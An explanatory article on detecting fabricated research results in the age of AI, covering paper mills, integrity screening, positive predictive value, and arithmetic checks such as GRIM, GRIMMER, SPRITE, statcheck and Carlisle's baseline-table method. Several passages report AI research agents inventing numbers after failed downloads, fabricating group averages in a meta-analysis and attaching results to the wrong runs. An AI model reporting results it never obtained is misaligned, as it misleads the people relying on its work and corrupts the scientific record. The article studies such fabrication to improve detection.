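# Can scientific integrity checks keep pace with results fabricated by AI?

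## What a fabricated result is and who checks for one

Scientific integrity checks are the procedures that journals, preprint servers (public archives of papers that have not been peer reviewed), universities and independent investigators use to look for research that did not happen as its authors describe. Some are programs that a publisher runs on every manuscript it receives. Others are slow investigations of a single paper, often by volunteers. These checks developed in response to people who invented numbers by hand or reused old figures, and later to paper mills, businesses that produce or broker papers and sell authorship of them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer source of fabricated results. They can produce a dataset, the tables and figures drawn from it, and the article that reports them.

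A fabricated result is a reported number, dataset, image or analysis that did not come from the measurement or computation described. The term applies regardless of intent, so it covers a table that a chatbot made up and an author pasted in without reading, as well as one that a fraudster made up deliberately.

Deliberate fabrication seems to be uncommon. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) cites a review of 21 surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to misconduct at least once and 14.7% reported having seen a colleague commit it. Journals had retracted fewer than one psychology article in 10,000 for misconduct. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the surveys cover scientists and the retraction rate covers papers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that journals miss most misconduct.

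### Four kinds of fabricated result

The crudest way to fabricate a result is to type made-up summary statistics, such as means, standard deviations and p-values, straight into the manuscript. Genuine summary statistics are calculated from raw data, which are the individual records or instrument files. In a clinical trial, the raw data are the individual participant data, with at least one row for each patient. If someone has made up the summary statistics, there are no raw data behind them, and the figures may contradict each other. A mean may be arithmetically impossible for the stated number of participants, or a p-value may not follow from the test statistic printed beside it.

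Other fabricators invent the raw data and then analyse them correctly. The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel claimed to collect data, without supervision, for his students and collaborators. Three young researchers noticed oddities in his files, including many duplicated rows, and the investigation that followed found invented data in 55 of his publications and 10 doctoral theses. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, point out that the standard tools for testing printed statistics will not flag such a paper if the invented records are plausible. Evidence of fabrication then has to come from the records themselves, or from signs that the study never took place.

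Stapel also altered existing datasets to produce the effect he wanted. Under US rules on research misconduct (Federal Register, 2024), this is falsification, which includes changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. The rules define fabrication separately, as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". An altered dataset is hard to spot because most of its rows are genuine, and an investigator may need the original file to see which ones changed.

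The newest kind comes from AI research agents, language-model systems that plan studies, run code and write up the results with little human help. These agents can report results they never obtained, even when nobody asked them to fabricate anything. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on agents in the Earth sciences, describes agents that filled variables named like model output with random numbers after a download failed. The kinds can also combine. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent writing a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, could not read one source's tables. It made up group averages in its code and ran a standard pooling formula on them.

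Agents also report real numbers in the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The researchers use "fabrication" only for numbers with no source. The wider definition above also includes numbers attached to the wrong run, because no run produced them as described.

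### Error, selective analysis and help with writing

An honest error in a paper can look just like fraud. Dror Kolodkin-Gal, who later founded the image-checking company Proofig, once mixed up microscopy images while sorting through hundreds of similar ones, and caught the mistake before publication, as Gerhard recounts in *Detection or Deception*. Had he missed it, readers would have seen an image that did not match its caption. To find misconduct under the Federal Register rules, an institution must show a significant departure from accepted practice, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and must give due weight to credible evidence of honest error. So an author who publishes an agent's invented numbers has published a fabricated result, but whether the author committed misconduct depends on what they knew and how careless they were.

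Selective analysis misleads readers, but it uses real measurements. A researcher tries several analyses and reports the one that gave a significant result, a practice known as p-hacking, or changes the outcome that a trial was set up to measure without disclosing it. One project compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans and found an average of 5.4 undisclosed new outcomes per trial, according to Mo and colleagues. The boundary between selective analysis and falsification is less clear when researchers leave data out. The social psychologist Dirk Smeesters admitted to dropping data to reach significance and called the practice common in his field. When a committee tried to check whether he had done anything worse, he said that the data had been lost when a home computer failed.

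A researcher who uses a chatbot to correct grammar or shorten a draft has not changed any results, though journals may still object if the researcher hides it. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance most publishers follow, now counts "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" among the misrepresentations that justify retraction. A program that recognises machine-written prose therefore does not test for fabrication. It can flag an honest paper because its English is polished, and it can miss a fraud if the author wrote the text without AI.

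### From submission to retraction

Publishers put out 5.7 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2024, up from 3.9 million five years earlier, according to *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) by STM, the trade association of academic publishers. STM also describes the several rounds of checks that a manuscript goes through.

Publishers first use software to examine email addresses, researcher ID numbers, references, text, images and signs that several submissions came from one source. This automated check, called screening, raises a warning, or flag, on some manuscripts so that a person can examine them. Many publishers share a system, the STM Integrity Hub, which according to STM (2026) screens 200,000 papers a month and intercepts about 1,000 submissions a month on suspicion of paper-mill activity. Systems like this mostly look for copied text, manipulated images and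 odd citations, and do much less to establish whether anyone measured the reported numbers.

An editor who thinks a manuscript is promising sends it to peer reviewers, usually two or three unpaid researchers in the same field. They judge the question, the methods and whether the conclusions follow, but they seldom see the raw data. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review*, a 2020 survey of 322 journal editors, found that 12% of journals required authors to post data in a trusted repository, while 57% encouraged sharing without requiring it. Of the 210 editors who took a clear position, 95% would support a reviewer who asked for raw data, but few outside the journals with mandatory policies would make acceptance depend on whether the authors provided it.

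Reviewers rarely ask for data, either. Most of those interviewed for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* did not request it when the conference did not require it. *Reproducibility and replicability in research* surveyed 452 professors in the United States and India, and one engineer said that time pressure kept them from running the code that authors had submitted. At *Proceedings B*, a Royal Society biology journal, however, 96.5% of submissions appeared to come with data or code, according to *From policy to practice*. That figure is based on what authors entered in the submission form, and nobody had confirmed that the files were there.

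Journals that ask for underlying data do not always receive it. In *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler (2026), editors of a biomedical journal that requests such data, describe suspect manuscripts with a clear question, consistent figures and conclusions that seemed to follow. Only closer examination turned up small oddities. They also report that, in recent months, three groups told them institutional rules forbade sharing individual patient data.

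A reviewer who suspects fraud is in an awkward position, as the historian Melinda Baldwin explains in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022). The reviewer can make the accusation in the report, tell the editor privately, or recommend rejection on other grounds and keep the suspicion to themselves. Baldwin gives the example of a paper by Michael LaCour and Donald Green that passed peer review at *Science*. Its problems were discovered only when another graduate student tried to repeat the survey.

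Some publishers check again just before acceptance to confirm that the peer review was substantive and to see what changed during revision. After publication, outsiders do most of the checking. Readers and volunteer investigators, often called sleuths, post concerns on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, or write to the journal. Some use data forensics, which means statistical and logical checks for signs of invented or altered numbers. The publisher then questions the authors and often their university. In US research with Public Health Service funding, the university is mainly responsible for investigating, and it must ask for an extension if it cannot finish within 180 days.

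Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* describes the three main ways an editor can mark the paper under COPE's guidance. A correction is for a small error that does not change the conclusions. An expression of concern is for significant and credible doubts when the evidence is inconclusive. Retraction requires clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that misconduct occurred. The medical editors' group ICMJE adds in *Scientific Misconduct* that editors cannot assume the author's earlier papers are sound.

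### How often a flag is right

Two numbers describe how well a check performs. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated papers that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest papers that it flags. An editor most wants to know the chance that a flagged paper is fabricated, which depends on both numbers and on the share of submitted papers that are fabricated.

Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 submissions, of which 2% are fabricated, and runs a check with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate.

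| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 flags, 160 are correct, or about one in four. Honest papers so outnumber fabricated ones that flagging a small fraction of them produces more flags than catching a large fraction of the fakes. Epidemiologists call the share of flags that are correct the positive predictive value. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and fabricated share *p*, it equals *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

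The fabricated share varies widely between journals. Reported proportions of paper-mill submissions range from 2% to 46%, according to Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. At 46%, about 93% of the same check's flags would be correct, so a journal could nearly act on a flag alone. At 2%, about three in four flags would fall on honest authors.

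Published accuracy figures can mislead when fakes are more common in the test sample than among real submissions. *Fake publications in biomedical science* tested a rule based on several warning signs on 400 known fakes and 400 presumed genuine papers. The rule caught 94% of the fakes with 11.5% false alarms, so about 89% of its flags were correct. If 2% of submissions were fake, about one flag in seven would be correct.

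Many detectors give each paper a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a paper is flagged. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more honest papers. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC compares one fake with one genuine item, it doesn't account for how rare fakes are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still give an editor many false alarms.

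A flag is only a reason to look more closely. Crone and Green likewise warn that statistical anomalies do not establish misconduct on their own.

### What keeping pace would mean

Integrity checks keep pace with fabrication if the share of fabricated papers they catch before anyone relies on them does not fall as such papers become more numerous and better made. Relying on a paper can mean using it to decide how to treat patients, including it in a meta-analysis or basing an experiment on it.

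The average retraction comes about 34 months after publication, and by then others have often used the paper. Mo and colleagues describe a 2025 study that traced 1,330 retracted randomised trials into 4,095 meta-analyses. Clinical guideline documents, 157 in all, drew on reviews that those trials had distorted, and only about 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

More fabricated papers and better fabricated papers strain the checks in different ways. If the number of fabricated papers in the worked example doubles to 400, the check still flags 80% of them, but it now raises 800 flags, 320 on fakes and 480 on honest papers. If the staff can examine only 650 flags, chosen at random, they reach about 260 fakes, and the share caught drops to 65%. If the staff can examine every flag but the new fakes are good enough to halve the check's sensitivity, it catches 160 of the 400. That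 is as many as before, so an integrity office that only counted its catches would not notice that the share caught had fallen from 80% to 40%.

Retractions grew by about 22% a year between 2000 and 2022, against about 6% for publications, which could reflect better policing, more fraud or both. Nobody knows how many papers are fabricated. *How to fight fake papers* compares estimates that 5% to 10% of submissions to two journals were fake with a study in which only about 0.01% of papers published in 2019 had been retracted as paper-mill products. A check's sensitivity, the share of fakes it catches, can be measured only on papers whose origin is already known, so much of the useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers made fakes themselves and counted how many the checks caught.

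## Four views on whether checks can keep pace

Nobody can count the fabricated results that went undetected, so people who work on research integrity can read the same evidence and expect very different things. Some think the checks will keep pace. Others think that looking for signs of fabrication in finished papers will eventually stop working, and some of them would rather have authors prove that they did the work. Still others think the checks already find more problems than journals can handle, so better checks would change little. Few people hold just one of these views, and several of the writers below appear under more than one.

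### Checks can keep up

The optimistic case rests on the marks that real research leaves in its numbers. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) makes this case for results tables in papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. To produce a genuine table, researchers train models, test them, compare them with older methods and decide what to report. As a result, gains are uneven, an improvement on one measure comes with a loss on another, the number of decimal places varies, and some cells are the difference or percentage change between neighbouring cells. A language model that invents a table skips this work and has to imitate all of these marks together.

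Huang and colleagues hypothesise that AI-made tables resemble human ones more closely in their titles, headings and row labels than in the numbers that accompany those labels, because the model has learned what a table in the field looks like but not which numbers the experiments would have produced. The fakes they generated had plausible headings, but the numbers were too tidy, with repeated values and smooth progressions. Their detector, which uses this mismatch, did worse on papers from a newer model than on papers from the model whose output it was trained on. They recommend it for choosing papers to review by hand, not as proof of fabrication.

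People who fabricate results to save themselves work seldom put much effort into the fake. Tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references, according to a *Nature* analysis that Greenbaum (2026) cites in *Scientific slop*. An author who did not check that a cited paper exists probably did not check the last digits of a standard deviation either. AI research agents can be just as careless. In *FABSCORE*, the misreported results that Chen, Zhao and colleagues caught usually contradicted logs that the agent had saved alongside its paper. But known fakes are mostly the ones that somebody caught, and those would look careless even if careful fakes were common.

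AI also makes checking easier. Elisabeth Bik, the best-known of the volunteer investigators who look for reused images, recalls in Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026) that she needed about a minute per paper when she checked 20,621 of them by eye. She still looks by eye, but she now also uses Imagetwin and Proofig, commercial programs that compare images with libraries of published ones. The programs can find a photograph that someone has flipped, resized and reused in another paper to represent a different protein. Bik says she could never have done that from memory, because she cannot remember a million other papers.

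Re-execution, or rerunning a paper's code to see whether it yields the reported numbers, used to take a researcher days or weeks. Chen and colleagues used a coding agent that reads the code, runs it where necessary and assesses each reported number. Human experts reviewed a sample of the fabrications it reported and agreed with nearly all of them, but they did not look for fabrications it had missed. The agent also could not reach a verdict on many claims, sometimes because the code was incomplete or the experiments would have taken too long to run. Still, if language models make fabrication easier, they make this kind of checking easier too.

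### Detection will fall behind

Dov Greenbaum, who holds posts in molecular biophysics at Yale and in law at Reichman University in Israel, thinks the forensic community is in an arms race that it is "structurally positioned to lose". He means that better tools will not be enough, because a fake is much easier to make than to expose. A few words typed into an image generator can produce a publishable western blot, a standard laboratory image of proteins. To show that the blot is fake, an investigator often needs the raw files, the instrument or the biological samples, which the suspected author usually has.

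Greenbaum compares this with the invented court cases that chatbots sometimes cite in legal documents. A lawyer can look up a case in an index and, if it is missing, conclude that the citation is false, but no index lists all the true links between genes and diseases. Repeating the study may not settle the matter either. Of 166 gene–disease associations studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently, so a failed replication is weak evidence of fabrication.

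He also thinks traditional forensic methods look for the wrong thing. Investigators developed them to find the mistakes people make when they fabricate by hand, such as copied image regions, impossible patterns of digits and data that are too clean. Models trained on real data can supply realistic noise. Huang and colleagues disagree with him outright and have measurements to support their view, but only from one field and a few models. His article, which he calls a conceptual analysis, does not test any forensic method.

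Others share his view, though. Reeves-McLaren (2026) writes in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* that materials scientists can no longer tell AI-made microscope images from real ones. Bik's work with image software supports the optimists, but she is pessimistic about images that were never photographs. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*, she calls it "really hard" to prove that an image is AI-generated, partly because journals compress pictures, which destroys the fine detail that a camera leaves behind.

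Slow retractions can do lasting damage in genetics. A false link between a genetic variant and a disease can pass from a paper into ClinVar, a public database used to interpret patients' genetic tests. AI systems that learn from the database may then "rediscover" the link, and Greenbaum warns that people will take the repetition for confirmation. Retracting the paper does not undo this, and he cites a finding that only 5.4% of passages citing a paper after its retraction acknowledged that it had been retracted.

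The cost argument applies much more strongly to proving fabrication than to suspecting it. A program can flag a manuscript for almost nothing, but somebody then has to find out whether the flag is right. The optimists are mostly talking about flagging, while Greenbaum is mostly talking about the investigation that follows. Both could be correct, in which case journals would accumulate flagged manuscripts that they cannot afford to investigate.

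### Authors should show that the work was done

One option is to ask researchers for evidence that a study took place, rather than judging whether the paper looks fake. Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) reached this view in *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, after getting ChatGPT to produce convincing measurements of quantum devices. They argue that this was easy largely because of how physicists publish. A paper typically shows five to ten datasets out of hundreds or thousands, and authors prefer those that fit a simple model. A fabricator therefore has to invent only a handful of clean results, of a kind that textbook equations already predict.

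The full record of a study is harder to fabricate. An experiment may run for months and leave thousands of files, with timestamps, temperatures, magnetic fields and amplifier settings. Each device also has its own pattern of peaks and shifts, which Frolov and Kravchenko call a "fingerprint", and this pattern should recur whenever someone measures the device again. Every extra file adds details that must agree with the rest. ChatGPT could not keep track of its own changes over a long series of manipulations, and the full data of a real study would have exceeded the amount of text it can handle at once.

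Frolov and Kravchenko considered other remedies and thought less of them. Someone using AI can take known statistical tests into account when fabricating data, and detectors of synthetic data would start a race between detection and fabrication. AI companies could add hidden marks to the data their models produce, but a fabricator could use another company's model. A blockchain record could show that nobody had changed a file since it was registered, but the file might have been false to begin with. They recommend sharing data only "for the time being", and note how much the models improved between their first tests, in 2023, and 2026.

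Reeves-McLaren, a materials scientist at the University of Sheffield, makes a related argument about single files. The X-ray diffraction pattern in a paper, which shows how a material scatters X-rays, may come from a file with two columns, angle and intensity, that anyone can make up in minutes. The original file from a large X-ray facility also records the beam energy, detector state, instrument geometry and collection time. These must fit together for a particular machine on a particular date, and the facility rarely publishes enough detail for an outsider to work out what they should be. He wants journals and funders to require the original files instead of encouraging them. He bases his argument on how the files are built and does not report anyone trying to forge one. He concedes that files from ordinary laboratory instruments are less complex.

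This approach is attractive because it reverses the imbalance of effort that Greenbaum describes. An honest laboratory only needs to organise and upload files it already has, while a fabricator would have to invent months of work. AI research agents can likewise save their code and logs as they go. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes a controlled study in which auditors judged research correctly 55% of the time without code, logs and records of each run, and 82% of the time with them.

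Some honest authors can't comply. A questionnaire study may leave only one spreadsheet, and hospitals may forbid researchers to share patient records. Verification can also fail for ordinary reasons. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers in agent-written papers back to the results they describe. Most of the claims it could not certify did have a genuine source, and the researchers warn against treating a failed verification as evidence that a claim is false. A journal that rejected every paper with incomplete records would turn away a lot of honest work, but accepting excuses freely would make it easy for fabricators to avoid the checks.

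### People and incentives set the limit

Bik's best-known project suggests that detection may not be the bottleneck. She and two colleagues found duplicated images in 782 of the 20,621 papers, and she reported most of them to the journals in 2015. By 2020, according to her slides, journals had corrected or retracted 35% of them. When she spoke to Retraction Watch ten years after publishing the work, the papers had received 177 retractions, 256 corrections and 42 expressions of concern, or about 60% in all. Her slides also list 9,451 problematic articles in total, with 1,682 retractions and 1,256 corrections.

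Duplicated images should have been among the easier cases, since an editor can see the duplication. Some of the delay may have been justified, because Bik's team thought only about half of the papers with duplications might involve fraud and had no measured false positive rate. But that hardly explains why a paper she reported in 2015 wasn't retracted until 2024. If journals take years to act on evidence that anyone can see, they are unlikely to act faster on a statistical anomaly that takes a specialist to explain.

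Wang and colleagues see the same limit across scholarly publishing. AI can write papers and even reviews quickly, but checking evidence and making accountable decisions still take a lot of work. They cite a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether published research was reproducible. Teams without AI scored 94% and teams assisted by AI scored 91%, but those led by AI scored about 37%. The experiment predates the strongest current models, so that gap may have narrowed. Wang and colleagues also warn that safeguards shift work rather than remove it, because people still have to check each detector's output, hear appeals and deal with false alarms.

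Others start with why people produce bad papers. In *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, Barnett and Spick (2026) say they have shown how an AI system can write a plausible new paper in 30 minutes, with no person choosing the hypothesis or interpreting the results. Students need papers to qualify, universities want them for league tables, and some fellowship committees reward a long publication list. Paper mills meet this demand, sometimes charging thousands of dollars. To reduce the demand, Barnett and Spick suggest that institutions drop publication requirements for students who do not need them, that universities leave the league tables, and that funders look at a researcher's five best papers.

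Many of the papers that worry them contain no fabricated results in the sense used here. Their authors take a public health dataset, test one of its many combinations of variables and write up the result. Spick and colleagues said in an earlier article, described in Times Higher Education's *Flood of AI-assisted research 'weakening quality of science'*, that many such papers still reported statistically significant findings of interest to scientists. By 2026 Barnett and Spick estimated that for some datasets mass-produced papers outnumbered legitimate ones by ten to one. These papers would rightly pass a fabrication check, but they take up the time of editors and reviewers who would otherwise be investigating suspected fakes.

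Reforming incentives is slow and does not help an editor with a suspicious manuscript today. It also addresses some kinds of fabrication better than others. An agent may invent a result for a user who wanted a real one and had no publication target to meet. Greenbaum would answer that the reward system affects the agent too, because a system trained on successful papers learns what gets published, which is not always what is true. That is a reasonable prediction, but he does not measure how much fabrication it explains.

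### Where the views fit together

The people who hold these views recommend many of the same things. Greenbaum wants new forensic methods, but also records of where data came from and more credit for replication. Barnett and Spick, who blame incentives, ask researchers to publish protocols and code as a "paper trail". Reeves-McLaren wrote a program that screens crystal-structure databases for errors. Wonkhe's *Detection tools won't save the scholarly record from the AI paper avalanche* calls detection software a necessary layer of defence while arguing for a change in academic culture.

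Automated checks and demands for proof of work can also strengthen each other. The coding agent used by Chen and colleagues works only if authors hand over their code, so a journal that demands proof of work gives automated checks more to examine. Screening, in turn, lets the journal limit its demands to flagged papers. The previous section's imaginary publisher flagged 650 papers, of which 160 were fabricated and 490 honest. Suppose it requests raw data for all 650, and that 90% of the honest authors but only 20% of the fabricators can produce convincing files. That leaves 49 honest papers and 128 fabricated ones under suspicion. The share of suspicions that are correct rises from one in four to 72%, and the publisher makes 650 requests instead of 10,000.

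The result depends heavily on how many honest authors can produce the files. If only half can, 245 honest papers stay under suspicion and the share of suspicions that are correct drops to about a third. The calculation also assumes that someone has time to open the files from all 650 papers. Fewer submissions would reduce that work, so people who want to change incentives and people who want raw data have good reason to support each other.

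### What they disagree about

**Do fakes keep a detectable trace?** For any check that sees only the finished paper, sensitivity minus false positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between fabricated and honest papers, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If models produced fakes with exactly the same distribution as honest papers, the distance would be 0 and the check would flag both equally often. In effect, Huang and colleagues expect the distance to stay large because the fake numbers don't come from an experiment, while Greenbaum expects it to shrink as models improve. Evidence that checks still work on fakes from models they weren't developed on would support Huang and colleagues. The answer may also differ between fields, since an equation can generate the cleanest physics data but not hospital records.

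**Can authors prove that work took place?** Asking for raw files can raise that limit but not lower it, because an editor can always ignore the extra material. How far it rises depends on whether real work leaves records that honest authors already have and fabricators would find hard to invent. Frolov and Kravchenko tested a consumer product that lost track during long tasks, but later agents may not have that problem. Even if the records remain hard to forge, journals would have to decide how to treat honest authors who have none.

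**Who gains when both sides adapt?** A fabricator can test a manuscript on a public detector before submitting it, without the journal knowing. But investigators can return to a published paper years later with better tools, as Bik does with image libraries. Barnett and Spick expect every measure to prompt a countermeasure. If journals asked for study plans in advance, for example, fraudsters could register thousands of them. Wang and colleagues found many laboratory experiments in which people got round a safeguard, but little direct evidence of authors doing so after a journal or conference had introduced one. Nobody yet knows whether real fabricators adapt that quickly or mostly don't bother.

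**Do editors act on flags?** If they do not, the other three questions matter much less. Bik's figures show long delays but not the reasons for them. A journal may lack the staff to investigate, fear a dispute with the authors or their university, or have investigated and found an honest mistake. More staff would fix the first problem, and more accurate checks might reduce the third. A journal that already knows a paper is unreliable and prefers not to act needs outside pressure.

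## Arithmetic and distribution checks on reported numbers

The dispute over whether fabricated results still leave a detectable trace is easiest to examine in a paper's printed numbers, which readers can check without asking the authors for anything. Arithmetical checks test whether any set of measurements could have produced a printed figure. They can prove that a number is wrong, but not why. Statistical checks estimate how often honest sampling would produce figures like those in the paper, so they can only show that a number is unlikely.

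### Means that no data could produce

The simplest arithmetic check is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means). Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, explain it with a made-up study in which 28 people drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The reported mean is 5.19. Every rating is a whole number, so the 28 ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean that rounds to 5.18, and a total of 146 gives one that rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 ratings has a mean of 5.19.

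To check a mean printed in a paper, an investigator multiplies it by the number of participants, rounds the result to a whole number, divides by the number of participants again, and sees whether the answer, rounded to the same number of decimal places, matches the printed mean. This takes a calculator and no raw data.

The test becomes less effective as groups get larger. A mean with two decimal places can end in any of 100 ways, from .00 to .99, but a group of 28 people can produce only 28 of them, so a mean picked at random would fail 72% of the time. With 75 people, it would fail 25% of the time. Above about 100 people, practically every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test is no longer useful. The chance of catching a failure rises with the number of invented means, and six random means from groups of 75 have an 82% chance of including at least one.

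Averaging several questions increases the number of possible means, just as adding people does. A five-question scale answered by 25 people has as many possible means as a single question answered by 125, which is too many for the test to work. The test can check percentages from larger groups, up to 1,000 people, because a percentage with one decimal place is a proportion with three. For example, a reported 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people is 29.0% and 247 is 29.2%.

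Brown and Heathers searched three leading psychology journals for articles that used rating scales. Of the 260 they examined, 71 had means they could test, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible mean. They requested data for the 21 most worrying articles and got enough information to check nine. All nine contained reporting errors, which appeared innocent. Some authors had dropped participants with missing answers but printed the original sample size. Others had copied the wrong figure. One had a spreadsheet formula that counted the first group's mean and standard deviation as two extra data points in the second group. For the other 12 articles, the researchers refused, did not reply, could not be reached or promised data that never arrived, so the cause of the impossible means is unknown.

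As far as anyone has been able to check, a GRIM failure in psychology is usually a mistake rather than fabrication. If half of all testable papers fail and only a few in a hundred are fabricated, nearly all the failures come from honest authors.

Checking an impossible mean against the test statistic can help distinguish a typing error from fabrication. Suppose two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, which give a *t* statistic of 2.31, and the author types 5.63 instead of 5.36. The mean of 5.63 fails GRIM, but it also doesn't match the printed *t*, because it would give 3.36. That mismatch points to a typing error. If an impossible mean matches its *t* statistic exactly, Brown and Heathers consider it a strong indication that someone entered invented means into an online calculator.

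Investigators can also misapply GRIM. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects examples from PubPeer and journal debates. Commenters often treat age as a whole number, although many trials calculate it from dates of birth and get fractions. In a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, a critic who assumed that each man had given one rating per odour found several impossible means. The authors replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, which would make some of those means possible. The result can also depend on whether a paper drops trailing zeros. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if it was rounded to one decimal place but impossible if it stands for 3.40.

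Whether a reported mean passes can depend on how an exact half is rounded. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group, the paper gave means of 5.67 and 5.77 for a whole-number score. The nearest totals give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78. The 2026 commentary counts both means as failures, but Brown and Heathers let an exact half round either way, so both would pass. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values, so here the stricter rule flagged a paper with other problems. It would also flag papers by honest authors whose software rounds differently.

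### Standard deviations and rebuilt datasets

A test called GRIMMER extends the reasoning to standard deviations. Suppose ten people give whole-number ratings, and a paper reports a mean of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 1.20. The ratings must add up to 35, and their squares must also add up to a whole number. A standard deviation of 1.20 would need the squares to add up to about 135.5, so the mean and standard deviation can't both be right. A sum of 135 gives 1.18, and the next possible value is 1.27, from a sum of 137. A sum of 136 is impossible because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so ratings with an odd total have squares with an odd total.

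GRIMMER shares GRIM's limit on group size and, according to Crone and Green, is unreliable with fewer than five people. It also allows for negative scores, so it can pass a standard deviation that would be impossible on the actual scale. It requires more guesses than GRIM about the authors' calculations, because the standard deviation has two common formulas.

SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) builds a dataset that would give the reported mean and standard deviation. The program starts with made-up values that have the right mean, then adjusts them until the standard deviation also matches. The investigator then judges whether real people could have behaved that way. The best-known example comes from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, which had published the mean and standard deviation of the number of carrots eaten by children aged three to five. SPRITE's reconstruction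 suggested that some of the children had eaten 46 or more. Investigators who applied GRIM, GRIMMER and other checks to four of the lab's papers found at least 150 inconsistencies, and journals eventually retracted 15 of its studies.

SPRITE finds only one of the many datasets that fit a reported mean and standard deviation. An odd-looking reconstruction is weak evidence unless every other dataset that fits is just as odd, and showing that may take further work.

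### Recomputing p-values

Statcheck is a program that finds statistical tests reported in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, such as *t*(30) = 1.96, p = .059, and recomputes the p-value from the other two numbers. Pleunes (2025) works through this example in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*. Because *t* is rounded, its true value could be anything from 1.955 to just under 1.965, so the p-value must lie between .0587 and .0600, which is consistent with the reported .059. If the recomputed and reported p-values fall on opposite sides of the .05 significance threshold, statcheck reports a gross inconsistency. Roughly half of published psychology papers contain at least one inconsistency, and about one in seven contains a gross one.

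Some of these are false alarms. Statcheck assumes that researchers tested for a difference in either direction. It can flag a correct p-value if they tested in only one direction and did not say so in words the program recognises, or if they adjusted their p-values because they ran many tests. Statcheck also misses many results because it reads only those in the exact format. An earlier validation study found that it detected 61.2% of the tests in a paper.

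Language models can fix the reading problem. Pleunes had one extract the test results and a script recompute them. In articles whose web version contained all the results, this method found 98.4% of them, and its verdicts were 97% to 99% accurate. The same approach worked badly for GRIM, because the mean, the group size and the description of the scale often sit in different parts of a paper, and the model had trouble identifying which means the test applied to. Pleunes used models available by mid-2025. Current ones are probably much better at gathering scattered details, but they still can't supply a group size that a paper doesn't report.

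### Baseline tables in clinical trials

GRIM rarely helps with large clinical trials, because their groups are often too big and their measurements, such as weight or blood pressure, are seldom whole numbers. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, developed a check based on random assignment. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to groups at random, so the groups should differ only by chance before treatment starts. Papers report each group's average age, weight and other characteristics in a baseline table.

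For each row of the table, the check uses the means, standard deviations and group sizes to calculate a p-value for the difference between the groups. If patients were assigned at random, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them fall above .9. Somebody who invents a table tends to make the groups too alike, because randomised groups are supposed to look alike, and this produces too many values near 1. Five unrelated rows would all exceed .9 by chance in about one in 100,000 trials. Too many values near 0 are also suspicious, because the groups then differ more than chance would explain.

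Carlisle ran the check on 5,087 trials for *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). They appeared between 2000 and 2015 in *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and six anaesthesiology journals, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Manufacturer. Retraction Watch (2017) counted 98 trials that the method identified, 16 of which journals had already retracted. The other 82 are about 1.6% of the 5,087 trials. When Carlisle grouped trials by author, the analysis also highlighted Joachim Boldt, Yoshitaka Fujii and Scott Reuben, three anaesthetists who already had multiple retracted trials, according to Mo and colleagues.

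These results are reassuring, but they do not give a sensitivity or a false positive rate, because nobody knows which of the 5,087 trials contained fabricated data. The method has succeeded with individual authors. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* describes a group led by Schietroma, whose baseline tables had unnatural distributions and whose results differed from everyone else's. The World Health Organization had used the group's trials in its guidelines on giving patients extra oxygen around surgery, but has since revised them. The papers have been retracted.

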